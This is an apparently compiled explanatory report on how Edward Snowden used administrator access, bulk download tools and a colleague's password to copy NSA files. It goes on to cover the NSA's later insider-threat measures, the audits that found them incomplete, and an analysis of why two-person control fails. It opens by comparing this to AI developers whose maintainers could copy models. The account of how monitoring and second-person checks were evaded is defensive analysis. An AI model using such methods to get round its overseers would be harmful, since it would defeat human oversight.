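# NSA controls on system administrators after the Snowden disclosures

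## What a system administrator can reach and how Snowden used it

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US government that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the agency as a system administrator in Hawaii, had copied and taken abroad. The NSA responded by requiring two authorised people for certain acts, promising to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent, and monitoring the remaining ones more closely. Agencies across the government built insider threat programs, which collect and act on signs that someone with authorised access may do harm, and began checking the records of cleared staff continuously instead of every few years. Companies that train AI models face a similar problem, because the people who maintain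 their machines can often copy the models.

### Administrators, clearances and need-to-know

A system administrator installs, configures and maintains computer systems. The job includes moving files when a server fills up, restoring deleted folders, and working out why a user cannot log in. None of this requires reading the files, but an administrator who can move a folder can usually open it, and one who can change its permissions can give themselves access.

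System administrators and some other users have privileged access, a higher level of access than normal processes and operations need. The Department of Defense Inspector General, the Pentagon's independent auditor, adopted this definition from the NSA in a 2016 audit. The auditors separately define data transfer agents as people whom an authorising officer approves to move data to or from a system on removable media such as USB drives and discs. One person can hold both permissions.

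An agency grants a security clearance when, after a background investigation, it decides to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a language research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance in 2005, and he then spent four months at the reception desk in its lobby as a "security specialist", his first job with the clearance. The clearance alone did not entitle him to read everything the government marks Top Secret. A cleared person also needs a "need-to-know", a reason in his present work to see the particular information.

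A computer enforces only the permissions on an account, so need-to-know restrains an administrator only where the system enforces it with a technical barrier that his account cannot override. By 2013 the NSA had deliberately lowered some of those barriers. General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, told the House committee on 18 June 2013 that the agency had moved from "need-to-know to the need-to-share" after the attacks of September 2001, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. He said Snowden had found some of his documents on internal web forums that the NSA ran for staff to share information. Around 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the network. However, users needed specific certificates to open the database of telephone records, and Alexander told the committee that Snowden would never have had access to it.

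### From the CIA to Hawaii

After his reception desk job, Snowden worked for less than a year as an administrator for BAE Systems on a CIA contract, and in August 2006 the CIA hired him directly. The committee describes the CIA post as entry-level technical support. In The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, Barton Gellman, a journalist who received NSA files from Snowden, describes a more impressive job, with six months of training and then a posting to Geneva under diplomatic cover to look after classified technology. Both descriptions could fit the same job. Snowden's supervisors abroad counselled him repeatedly about his conduct, and by January 2009 the CIA had assigned him back to the Washington area. That spring he joined Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought the same year.

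Snowden kept his clearance as he changed jobs, but concerns about him did not always reach the people vetting him. NSA security staff checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March 2009, found nothing against him and approved him on 7 April. They missed an entry added after their check because the database's alerts apparently did not work. Government reviewers have redacted the entry's contents, but it was enough for the CIA to refuse him access to its information in 2010, when Dell tried to place him there. A periodic reinvestigation that ended in May 2011 still found nothing derogatory. The investigators had not spoken to his CIA supervisors, and their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend.

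At the end of March 2012 Snowden moved to Hawaii, still with Dell, as a general system administrator for the NSA. Most of the staff there had just moved to a new building, but technical support stayed in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground aircraft assembly site from the Second World War. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers, so bulk copying was a normal part of it.

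Accounts differ on when Snowden began copying files for himself. The committee dates the mass downloads from 12 July 2012, a few weeks after he quarrelled by email with a manager about a software update that had crashed servers at several sites. The Pentagon's auditors date the copying from August 2012 to May 2013. A Reuters report carried by Dawn, *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), puts the start in April 2012. Snowden has called the March 2013 congressional testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, his breaking point, but that testimony came at least seven months after the latest of these start dates.

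### Gathering the files and carrying them out

The committee thought that none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. But Clapper described him to senators as a highly skilled professional who was good at "staying below the radar", according to MPR News' *NSA*, a news report of February 2014. Perhaps copying the files was easy and knowing what the agency would notice was harder.

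Snowden began with bulk download programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators' legitimate use. He gave them lists of internal web pages and took whatever was there, without trying to select programs that touched on privacy. He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, including those of people deciding on a job he had applied for, where he looked for the hiring files. The committee says he asked several colleagues for their credentials to get material his own account could not open.

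At first Snowden stored the results on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed that the drive was taking up far more space than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The automated defences didn't catch him either, because his duties involved large transfers between servers, so his copying set off no alert for abnormal traffic.

Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. In late August 2012 he asked for a workstation that paired a physical desktop computer with a virtual desktop running on central servers. Such workstations were common in Hawaii at the time, and he needed no special approval. The committee calls this arrangement a loophole. Most of its explanation remains secret, but the public part indicates that he moved data off the network, intending to copy it to removable media.

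In late March 2013, Snowden changed employers again, to Booz Allen Hamilton. Reuters described him as a system administrator there too, but the committee described him as an analyst who helped defend military networks against foreign hackers. The new job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk did not have the kind of workstation he needed to remove them. He had no work reason to visit his old building, but he drove twenty minutes back to it after hours and removed the files from there.

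On 15 May Snowden told his supervisor he needed two weeks of medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to come back, and reported him to NSA security on 5 June. The Guardian published the first story that day. He flew to Moscow on 23 June.

### The colleague's password

The best-documented case of borrowed credentials comes from the NSA. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo to the staff of the House Judiciary Committee, describes what a civilian employee admitted to the FBI on 18 June 2013. Alexander told the House the same day that certificates protected the telephone records.

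Such a certificate is a digital ID that its owner unlocks with a password. The civilian let Snowden use his certificate to reach classified information on NSANet, the agency's internal network, although he knew that Snowden had been refused that access. At Snowden's request, he typed the password at Snowden's terminal. According to Bauman, Snowden captured the password, which gave him even greater access. Snowden had clearance to work on a classified network but not the need-to-know required for this material, and the civilian's certificate and password let him bypass that requirement.

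The civilian did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything. The NSA revoked the civilian's clearance in November 2013, and he resigned in January 2014. A service member and a contractor had lost their access in August 2013 for lapses that Bauman did not describe.

Snowden denied stealing passwords in a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, some weeks before the memo, so he was not replying to it. "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers," he said, as quoted by MPR News. Reuters had already reported that several employees lost their assignments after giving him login details, a story relayed in WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data*. The second part of his denial is compatible with one colleague having helped him, but the first part contradicts Bauman. The civilian's admission is good evidence that he lent his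 certificate, but much weaker evidence that Snowden captured his password, since Bauman says he did not notice the capture. That claim must rest on other evidence, presumably forensic, which the memo does not set out.

### How much he took

The official figure for what Snowden took is about 1.5 million documents. The Pentagon's auditors use this figure without showing how it was calculated. The House committee says the documents came from two networks, NSANet and a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share, and that the total excludes 374,000 blank documents from an Army message system.

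In 2014, Kelley's *The US Now Thinks Snowden Took 1.5 Million Documents* reported that officials thought Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, down from an earlier estimate of 1.77 million. The Daily Beast's *Snowden Took Less Than Feared* divided the total into three groups: about 300 documents already published, 200,000 that officials believed he had given to the press, and 1.4 million that they thought he had taken but could not locate.

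Critics object that these totals count files Snowden could reach as files he took. Techdirt's *Pentagon Report That Supposedly Shows How Much Harm Snowden Caused* argued that the larger estimate, then about 1.7 million, assumed that Snowden had taken everything he "touched". Gellman supports this point by quoting two officials. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" whatever he could reach, and Alexander said that the NSA could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Gellman acknowledges that he is an interested party, because he wrote some of the stories and was writing a book. But Clapper, who was not sympathetic to Snowden, told the columnist David Ignatius in June 2014 that investigators now thought there was a lot that Snowden had looked at but "couldn't pull down". In the same column, reprinted as Lawrence Journal-World's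 *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, Clapper still called the damage "profound".

The committee does, however, cite NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from December 2014 and January 2015, later than Clapper's remark, so investigators may by then have had better evidence. Those papers are classified. Based on what is public, 1.5 million is best read as the government's estimate and probably as an upper bound. The NSA would not have needed to rely on an assumption if it had good records of what was copied.

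### How far to trust the committee

Much of this account relies on the House committee's report, which its members adopted unanimously in September 2016. The committee published a short summary at once and a redacted full text in December. To avoid interfering with a future prosecution, its staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA co-workers and supervisors. They spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues, so the remarks attributed to the colleagues are third-hand at best.

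When the summary appeared, Gellman called four of the committee's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty "egregiously false". The summary attributed Snowden's Army discharge to shin splints, but Army paperwork that Gellman had examined recorded stress fractures. It also said Snowden had no high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman gave the diploma's number. The Intercept, two of whose founders had received files from Snowden, noted in *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) that the full text included evidence against the summary on both points. emptywheel's blog post *Working Thread* objected to the claim that this was the most damaging theft in the history of US intelligence, because the committee took it from testimony given in early 2014, and other serious breaches had happened since.

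These errors are a reason to discount what the committee says about Snowden's character and motives. They matter less to its account of how he copied the files, because the committee based that account on the NSA's own reconstruction, and the NSA had little to gain from exaggerating how easy the copying had been.

### The weaknesses

System administrators had broad reach partly because the NSA kept poor records of who had access. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that, before its reforms, the NSA did not know how many people held privileged access. It also did not know how many data transfer agents it had, because it kept that list by hand and the list had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

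A certificate shows whose key was used but not who used it, so borrowed credentials are a weakness. WNYC cited trust among vetted colleagues as one reason people were less careful. If so, the clearance system weakened the certificate system by encouraging that trust.

Press reports that monitoring software was missing in Hawaii are reasonably well supported. Current and former officials told Reuters in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed the most up-to-date anti-leak software there before Snowden joined Booz Allen. One of them said the main reason was insufficient bandwidth. The officials were anonymous, and an NSA spokeswoman declined to discuss the schedule, but Clapper later acknowledged publicly that the Hawaii station had weaker security than headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to the committee, Hawaii did have some monitoring, with logs of what users did on ordinary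 workstations and alerts for unusual traffic. Better software might have caught Snowden, or it might have treated his transfers as routine administration, as the existing alerts did.

The most basic gap was that one person could choose files, copy them and carry them out without anyone else's agreement. The committee lists three fairly simple changes that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting malicious use of bulk download programs, disabling drives on the workstations of staff who did not need removable media for their work, and requiring two-person control over transfers to such media. Two-person control was among the forty security measures the NSA began in June 2013. Automatic detection must distinguish an administrator's legitimate copying from malicious copying, which the NSA's alerts had failed to do. A second person at the transfer could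 at least have asked what was on the drive.

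## NSA's forty security measures and the audit that tested them

The NSA called its forty measures Secure the Net. It was already reviewing its security when the first Snowden stories appeared. The list changed as the work went on, and forty is the total the agency gave Congress in June 2015.

The measures fell into three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and closer oversight of staff. They were meant to provide layered protection, so that someone who got past one control would still have to get past the others. The Department of Defense Inspector General printed the list as an appendix to its 2016 audit, but the government blacked out all but seven of the titles before releasing it. The public part of the list therefore doesn't show whether the NSA also adopted the House committee's other two fixes, detecting misused download programs and disabling unneeded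 drives.

The NSA's Technology Directorate, under the Chief Information Officer, led the work, but every directorate took part. The NSA's director set a deadline of June 2015. Officials later told the auditors that he had agreed to extend it for eight measures, but the paperwork they produced did not support this. In June 2015 the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees it had completed 34 of the 40. According to the House Intelligence Committee, four were still outstanding in August 2016, so the NSA had apparently finished only two more in fourteen months.

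### What Congress asked and what the auditors tested

The figure of 34 was the NSA's own count. In December 2015 Congress passed the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2016 as part of a large spending bill. A classified annex to the act required the Pentagon's inspector general to assess whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited and completed all the measures. Congress's reasons are also secret, but the request was a natural one because Congress had only the NSA's word on its progress.

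The Defense Department's inspector general's office (DoD OIG) announced the audit in a memo dated 6 January 2016 and called it the first in a series. The auditors worked from January to July and issued their report, DODIG-2016-129, on 29 August.

They did not try to test all forty measures. They chose seven that they thought carried a higher risk for the NSA's ability to secure access to its networks, protect against insiders and oversee people with privileged access. They also chose four places to visit:

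- NSA Washington, the agency's headquarters
- NSA Texas, one of its four regional centres (the others are in Georgia, Hawaii and Colorado)
- the Utah Data Center
- the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, a research site where the NSA is a tenant and not the host

At these sites the auditors interviewed the managers of data centres and machine rooms, compared local procedures with NSA policy, reviewed logs, and tried to get into the server racks. They tested whether two-stage authentication, an additional login check, kept people out of systems they were not approved to use. They watched how the NSA handled requests for privileged access and interviewed a sample of the people who held it. The NSA could not supply headcount records from before and after its cuts, so the auditors pieced the numbers together from emails that included statistics.

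The audit went beyond reviewing paperwork, but the auditors selected the four sites and the interviewees by a non-statistical method, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole agency. The seven measures were not a random sample of the forty either, so the results don't show how the other 33 were going. The auditors also did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had done his copying, which seems a surprising omission given what Congress had asked.

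Outsiders can also read only part of the auditors' report. Courthouse News reported that The New York Times and its reporter Charlie Savage sued for the report after waiting a month for the Defense Department to produce it. Kahn (2017) recorded in *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms* that the newspaper had published a redacted version by 16 June 2017. The redactions cover the number of people with privileged access, how the additional login check works and much of the wording of the recommendations.

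The delay made old findings look new. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA was "still not fully implementing" the necessary protections, but the auditors had finished their work eleven months earlier, and the agency had since reorganised the management of its computers.

### The score

Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General judged that the NSA had effectively implemented two of the seven measures, partially implemented two and not effectively implemented three. The table lists these verdicts beside the dates on which the NSA had recorded the measures as complete.

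| Measure (and its number on the NSA's list) | NSA recorded it as complete | Auditors' verdict, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New system administration model (22) | December 2014 | Effective |
| Count of system administrators (34) | August 2013 | Effective |
| Two-person control over data centres and machine rooms (21) | Still in progress | Partial |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators (4) | Still in progress | Partial |
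| Fewer people with privileged access (35) | July 2013 | Not effective |
| Fewer data transfer agents (33) | March 2014 | Not effective |
| Monitoring of privileged users (36) | No public date | Not effective |

Both effective measures were largely groundwork. One, a new administration model, sorted administrators into tiers and limited each tier's access according to its tasks. The policy defining those tiers is dated 20 January 2016, two weeks after the auditors announced their audit and more than a year after the NSA had recorded the measure as complete. The timing may be a coincidence. In the other, the NSA counted its administrators and removed privileged access from people who did not need it.

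The NSA did less well with the measures that would have hindered an insider. Staff had left server racks unlocked, and the additional login check did not yet cover every high-risk user. The numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents rose after the NSA recounted them, and it did not monitor everyone with privileged access. Government Executive (2017) quoted the auditors' overall conclusion that the NSA's actions "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats".

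The NSA had recorded completion dates for four of these measures, but the auditors upheld only two of them. Congress therefore could not safely take the count of 34 "completed" measures at face value. The result does not show that half of the 34 were unfinished, because four is a small sample and the auditors had deliberately picked higher-risk measures. The audit could not give Congress a better total either, because the auditors had examined only seven measures.

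### Why the NSA thought it had finished

The auditors traced the three failures to the lack of a strategy. The NSA had chosen its measures, and the steps it thought would satisfy each one, in working groups and other ad hoc meetings that nobody documented. It had not decided in advance how to tell whether a measure was complete.

A measure such as "reduce the number of data transfer agents" needs a starting figure and a target. Without them, an agency can declare success after almost any action. The NSA's starting figure was an estimate that its own officials called unsubstantiated. The agency compared it with the number of requests it later received for data transfer rights, saw that the new number was lower, and considered the measure complete.

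The NSA also did the work in an odd order. It recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month before it recorded finishing its count of system administrators, who make up a large part of the privileged users.

The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. Organisations normally use a risk assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, to decide which controls to build first. The auditors found that the NSA did not assess the risks to its operating environment until April 2016, almost three years after it began the measures and ten months after the deadline for completing them.

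Record-keeping was also poor. The internal reports on each measure contained little about what staff had done. Officials admitted writing some of the reports after declaring the measures complete, so those reports could not have been the basis for the declarations.

This diagnosis explains the premature claims of success very well, but some of the other shortcomings less well. An unlocked server rack, for example, is a failure of everyday discipline. A better strategy document would not have prevented it, although a plan that included regular inspections might have.

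### The NSA's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's Chief Information Officer, responded for the agency and called its progress "a good news story". He said the agency had improved its security considerably while keeping a vast and complicated network running. He wrote that no single control could remove the danger, so the NSA relied on layers of them. He added that the move towards sharing information had changed how the intelligence agencies' computers worked, and that the NSA was doing most of the technical work of adapting to it.

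Smithberger wanted the auditors to soten two passages, one of which was the remark that the NSA had acted before assessing risk. He proposed words such as "tactical", "sense of urgency" and "reactionary", and explained that the agency had skipped strategising because it urgently needed to limit the insider threat after June 2013. The auditors accepted that the approach had been tactical and reactionary but said that the NSA should still have developed a strategy, and they left the passage unchanged.

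The NSA seems to have been right to close obvious gaps first and plan later. In the summer of 2013 it did not know how Snowden had done everything he did, or whether someone else was about to copy him. But urgency is a much weaker excuse for not producing a risk assessment until 2016, and it does not explain why officials reported measures to be complete when they were not.

Smithberger also objected that the auditors had implied the NSA could at some point eliminate insider risk, which he said was not feasible. The auditors also agreed with that, and agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but they said it could have done more and again declined to change the text. No security program can eliminate all insider risk, but the auditors had measured the NSA against the seven goals it had set for itself, and none of them required that.

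The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, but its plans did not fully address them. Smithberger's strategy for two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and his monitoring plans did not cover everyone with privileged access. He also did not say how the NSA would ensure that the people approving privileged access or data transfer rights applied a consistent standard. The auditors asked him to respond again by 27 September 2016.

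### The second audit

By then the NSA had moved on to a broader program, Secure the Enterprise, launched in the summer of 2015. DoD OIG's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) examined parts of both programs. Its findings are almost entirely redacted, but some of the recommendations and much of the NSA's reply are readable. The auditors recommended that the NSA's director check whether the measures the agency had reported as complete were sufficient to meet their goals. They also asked for a comprehensive plan with metrics, so the problems of 2016 had evidently persisted.

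This time the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, conceded in November 2017 that the agency had lacked "a prioritized comprehensive strategy" and had not been able to carry out its plans fully. The reply also included an explanation missing from the public part of the first audit. The Chief Information Officer was responsible for putting the measures in place, but until August 2016 directly managed only the agency's general office computing and its large mission systems. Other directorates ran the rest, including many of the networks that needed the measures. The reorganisation of August 2016 put all of the NSA's networks under one directorate.

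In its reply, the NSA contradicts the first audit on one point by stating that Secure the Enterprise, "like the STN [Secure the Net] effort that preceded it", began with a formal risk assessment. The director approved the newer program's assessment in August 2015, so the NSA may well have done some of this work before April 2016. But a formal assessment at the start of Secure the Net in 2013 is hard to reconcile with what the deputy chief information officer told the auditors, or with Smithberger's own account of a reactionary approach. Both accounts were admissions against the agency's interest and were made closer to the events, so they deserve more weight than a parenthetical remark made a year later.

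The NSA also described a new way to decide when a measure was complete. A designated official had to verify every item on each network's checklist. Twelve teams helped network owners comply, and a dashboard showed the percentage of each network that a given control covered. People checked by hand whatever software could not. This process was much closer to the standard that the auditors had found missing. The NSA expected to finish by mid-2018 and invited the auditors back to look.

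The auditors still classed eight of their ten recommendations as unresolved, meaning that managers had not agreed to act or had not proposed actions that would address the problem. One of the eight was to check whether the measures described as complete were actually complete.

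## Two-person control over machine rooms and data transfers

Within weeks of the first Snowden stories, the NSA promised a "two-man rule" with two separate controls. An administrator would need a second authorised person to enter a server room, and also to copy data onto removable media. Accounts of the NSA's reforms often group the rule with two-stage authentication, an extra login check that, judging by its name, involves only the administrator.

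Snowden collected his files over the network from an office computer, so a rule about entering server rooms would not have affected his downloads. A rule about removable media could have stopped him from carrying the files out.

### What the NSA's leaders promised

On 23 June 2013 Alexander told ABC News that the NSA was introducing ways to track what its administrators were doing and taking, and added, "A two-man rule." Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?*, which quoted him, explained that the rule requires two people with separate credentials for access to sensitive resources.

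Alexander added in July that an administrator like Snowden would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present. He said the NSA now locked the server rooms that held such data and let only teams of two enter. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would adopt the same safeguards after a pilot at the NSA. He warned that the rule would take time to spread across the agency, which had some 15,000 sites to fix. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog post *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013) reproduces a news report of these statements.

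It is unclear what Alexander counted as a site. The NSA has a headquarters and four regional centres, so he probably meant rooms or points on the network rather than whole installations. The NSA would have had to fix more than 20 sites a day, including weekends, to meet the director's deadline of June 2015.

In September, Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief technologist and information officer, described the rule for removable media in an NPR report carried by Arizona Public Radio (2013). Some NSA computers had USB ports that accepted thumb drives when the disclosures began. Anderson said the agency had since locked these down, so that they were "all in two-person control areas". He also promised that anyone with administrator privileges was "not going to do anything alone".

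That last promise goes further than any publicly known control. Of the seven measures whose titles the government has released, only the rule for data centres and machine rooms requires a second person. The House committee's report describes another two-person rule, for removable media. Administrators do most of their work over the network, from their desks, and nothing public shows that this work required a second person. The NSA may have had such a rule among the measures whose titles are still secret.

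The press tended to repeat the broad version of the two-person rule. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) described the general idea as being that one employee can't see sensitive information unless another approves. Taken literally, this would require an analyst to get a colleague's permission to open each report, and the NSA could hardly have functioned that way.

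### How each control works

A machine room or data centre holds the servers that store and process an agency's data. Under two-person access, someone who needs to work on the equipment gets approval from whoever controls the room, then enters only with another approved person. A log should show who went in, with whom and when. The NSA had a policy on securing data centres from July 2010, before Snowden moved to Hawaii, and revised it in May 2014.

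Two-person control over machine rooms protects against physical tampering, for example someone pulling out a disk or plugging in a device. It does not limit what an administrator does remotely. It also depends on the two people watching each other once inside, because they can enter together and then work at opposite ends of the room.

Someone who needs a file moved using removable media asks an approved data transfer agent, and under two-person control another authorised person takes part in or watches the copying. The NSA has not published its own steps, but a useful record of each transfer would name both people, the files, the destination and the reason. Anderson's description leaves some doubt about how strict the NSA's version was, because putting every usable port in a "two-person control area" ensures that someone else is nearby, but not necessarily that they look at the files.

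Even a careful witness has trouble checking a large transfer. He can read a few file names, but he cannot read thousands of documents or see inside an encrypted archive. An insider can also avoid removable media by printing. In 2022 inspectors found that NSA staff did not consistently control documents sent to shared printers, some of which staff could not keep in sight.

Two-stage authentication applies when an administrator logs in, and apparently no colleague approves the session. The agency approved his access earlier, when it granted his privileges, and the system can record which account logged in and when. The extra check makes a stolen password less useful, so it addresses part of what the NSA says Snowden did with his colleague's certificate. It may not help when the colleague cooperates, as this one did by typing his password at Snowden's terminal, because he might have completed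 the extra check too. An administrator who logs in properly as himself can also still misuse everything his account can reach.

### Nuclear weapons, code keys and Manning's discs

The American military has long barred anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components. Two people must be present, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong, since a guard who knows nothing about warheads could watch a technician sabotage one without noticing.

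After the John Walker spy case, Schneier notes, the Navy introduced two-man control for cryptographic keys, the secret settings that let a machine encrypt and decrypt messages. Walker, a Navy warrant officer, had sold keys to the Soviet Union for years before the FBI arrested him in 1985. Under two-man control, one person can no longer secretly photograph a list of keys. But Walker had also recruited a Navy friend, his brother and his son, which shows that an insider with enough time can find accomplices.

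Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. The Pentagon then disabled writing to removable media on most computers on that network and called for two people to handle transfers from classified to unclassified systems. Three years later, by Anderson's account, some computers at the NSA, which runs its own networks, still had ports that accepted a thumb drive.

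One commenter on Schneier's post doubted that the two-person rule carries over well from military key material to system administration. He argued that key material is a physical object that people move according to a well-planned procedure, so an observer can easily see any departure from it. Administrators, he said, spend much of their time fixing things for which no procedure exists, and they handle data that anyone can copy with almost no effort, without the original going missing. Another commenter pointed out that two people need only a moment to launch a missile, but two administrators would have to sit together for hours and would come to trust each other.

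These are the opinions of pseudonymous readers, but the arguments are sound, and they apply more strongly to one control than the other. Two-person control suits room entry and file copying much better than it suits administration in general, because entering a room or copying files to a drive is a separate event with a beginning and an end, like opening a safe, while administrators type commands all day.

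### What a second person adds

A simple calculation helps to show where two-person control is likely to fail. Suppose a thief needs a colleague to approve a transfer. Let *r* be the probability that the colleague approves without checking, and *c* the probability that a colleague who doesn't approve carelessly is in on the theft. If every honest check catches the thief, the theft passes with probability

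*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

If the risk of careless approval is *r* = 0.1 and the risk of collusion is *c* = 0.001 (both invented figures), the theft passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, or about 10 percent. Careless approval accounts for more than 99 percent of that total. Halving the risk of collusion would barely change the total, while halving the risk of careless approval would reduce it to about 5 percent.

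With numbers anything like these, boredom is a larger problem for two-person control than conspiracy, though people discussing it tend to think of conspiracy first. Petréa Mitchell, another of Schneier's readers, predicted that managers would expect two administrators to finish in half the time and press them to split up, or that one would work while the other played with a phone.

The formula is generous to the defender, because an honest colleague who checks can still miss the theft. If *m* is the probability that he does, the theft passes with probability

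*r* + (1 − *r*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

If *m* is 0.2, also an invented figure, the result rises from 10 to about 28 percent. A real example is the fellow administrator in Hawaii who asked about Snowden's overfull network drive and accepted his answer. An agency can lower *m* by choosing a second person who understands the work and by requiring a stated reason that this person can verify.

Someone stealing data over many months also has to get past the check repeatedly. If each attempt has a 28 percent chance of success, three transfers in front of three different colleagues would all succeed only about 2 percent of the time. This assumes the colleagues' decisions are independent, which they would not be if the thief could choose his partner, because he would pick someone who never looks and ask that person every time. An agency can prevent him from choosing by assigning the second person at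 random or rotating the pairs every few months.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Snowden could try a search, find nothing and try again without anyone noticing. A thief who must have a colleague witness each transfer risks exposure on every attempt, and may not try at all. Deterrence is perhaps the best argument for the rule, although nobody has published a measurement of it.

### What the Pentagon's auditors found

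This arithmetic doesn't apply if the thief can bypass the second person. The Department of Defense Inspector General rated two-person access to machine rooms as only partly implemented in 2016, mostly because of what people could do once inside.

The auditors saw unlocked server racks and unsecured sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited: NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and the laboratory at North Carolina State University. Locked racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) limit which machines people can touch, even in a room that requires two people. The auditors also found that the NSA was not sufficiently overseeing people and equipment inside the rooms.

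The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys. The public text does not specify which keys, but the auditors mention them together with the unlocked racks, so they probably meant physical keys. If so, locking the racks would be of little use unless someone also controlled who held the keys.

However, a heading in the audit indicates that staff consistently followed the process for authorising people to enter, though the government has redacted most of the surrounding text. The NSA appears to have controlled entry to the rooms reasonably well but paid less attention to what was inside them.

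The NSA sensibly started two-stage authentication with its highest-risk administrators, but it had not extended the check to all of them, or to all its other system and network administrators. Officials told the auditors that they had followed no formal process and set no specific criteria when they decided which users in one of the administrator tiers to include first. Without criteria, the NSA could not show that it had picked the riskiest people. Partial coverage also reduces risk by less than the share of accounts covered, because an insider who wants to borrow an account can look for one that the check does not protect.

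The audit did not cover two-person control over transfers to removable media, only the related effort to reduce the number of data transfer agents.

### The same finding, year after year

The NSA also has its own inspector general, whose inspectors visit its sites and report to Congress twice a year. These reports were entirely classified until 25 July 2018, when the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2018) issued its first public version, covering October 2017 to March 2018. It listed significant findings that were still outstanding, including that the NSA had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. Nextgov called this perhaps the most striking item. All the listed findings were at least six months old, according to Nextgov, so the problem dates from 2017 at the latest.

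Defense One (2019) reported that the finding appeared again a year later. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2021 to March 2022 still included it, under a heading that named Secure the Net, Secure the Enterprise and insider threat. The report for April to September 2022 repeated it word for word, four years after the NSA's expected date for finishing its verified checklists.

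The inspectors wrote that two-person controls "are not properly implemented", but did not give the number of rooms or sites. Because the sentence summarises many inspections, a few bad sites could have kept the finding on the list while most of the agency improved, or the failure could have been widespread. At the end of September 2022 the NSA had 351 open recommendations from inspections, of which 172 were less than a year old and 11 were more than five years old, but the published figures do not show which of them concerned two-person control.

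Details in the same report make it unlikely that the sentence was just left over from old inspections. At the NSA's office serving the military commands for North American air defence and homeland defence, inspectors found unsecured equipment racks and staff unofficially managing the equipment spaces. They also found that the office serving US Special Operations Command lacked data centre security. These are small outposts, but the Pentagon's auditors had found the same problem of unsecured racks in Texas, Utah and North Carolina six years earlier.

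The inspector general also audited removable media. In the report for the period ending in March 2022, the office warned that failing to manage and monitor what goes in and out on removable media could compromise classified information or bring malicious software onto critical networks. The NSA said it had put technical and administrative controls in place and was improving the process. The office planned to review this work by 30 September 2022, but was still reviewing and testing it on that date.

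Throughout these years, the inspectors also reported removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses. Scanning guards more against harmful files coming in than secrets going out, but it is a basic step in a supervised transfer. If staff often skipped it, they may not have done the other steps carefully either.

### When the public descriptions stopped

The public reports never included the result of the removable-media test, because their format changed. The NSA inspector general's office last described the two-person finding in its report for April to September 2022, published on 7 February 2023. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2022 to 31 March 2023* (2023), published on 15 June 2023, has an appendix that lists open recommendations only by date, report number and recommendation number. The next two reports kept the same appendix,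 and the report for October 2025 to March 2026 still lists open recommendations by number.

The most likely reason is that Congress rewrote the reporting requirements for inspectors general in December 2022. The new appendix follows the revised wording, so the lack of reporting on the machine rooms since then is not evidence that the NSA fixed them or that it is hiding a failure to do so.

The Pentagon's auditors mention an audit of server security that the NSA's inspector general issued on 19 June 2015. The list that the inspector general's office published in June 2023 includes one open recommendation from an audit with the same date. This is probably the same audit. If so, the NSA had left at least one recommendation about its servers open for nearly eight years. The list does not describe the recommendation.

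That report also describes a senior executive who gave an executive assistant the passwords to the executive's profile on a classified system. The assistant used the profile to do administrative work on the executive's behalf. Apparently neither intended to steal anything, but ten years after a colleague's password helped Snowden in Hawaii, a senior NSA official was still sharing passwords for convenience, and whatever login checks applied to the profile did not prevent it. The inspector general's yearly security review was more favourable in 2022. It rated the NSA's management of identities and access at level 3 of 5, which means the agency had consistently implemented its policies, though that evidently did not rule out lapses like this one.

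### Cost and delay

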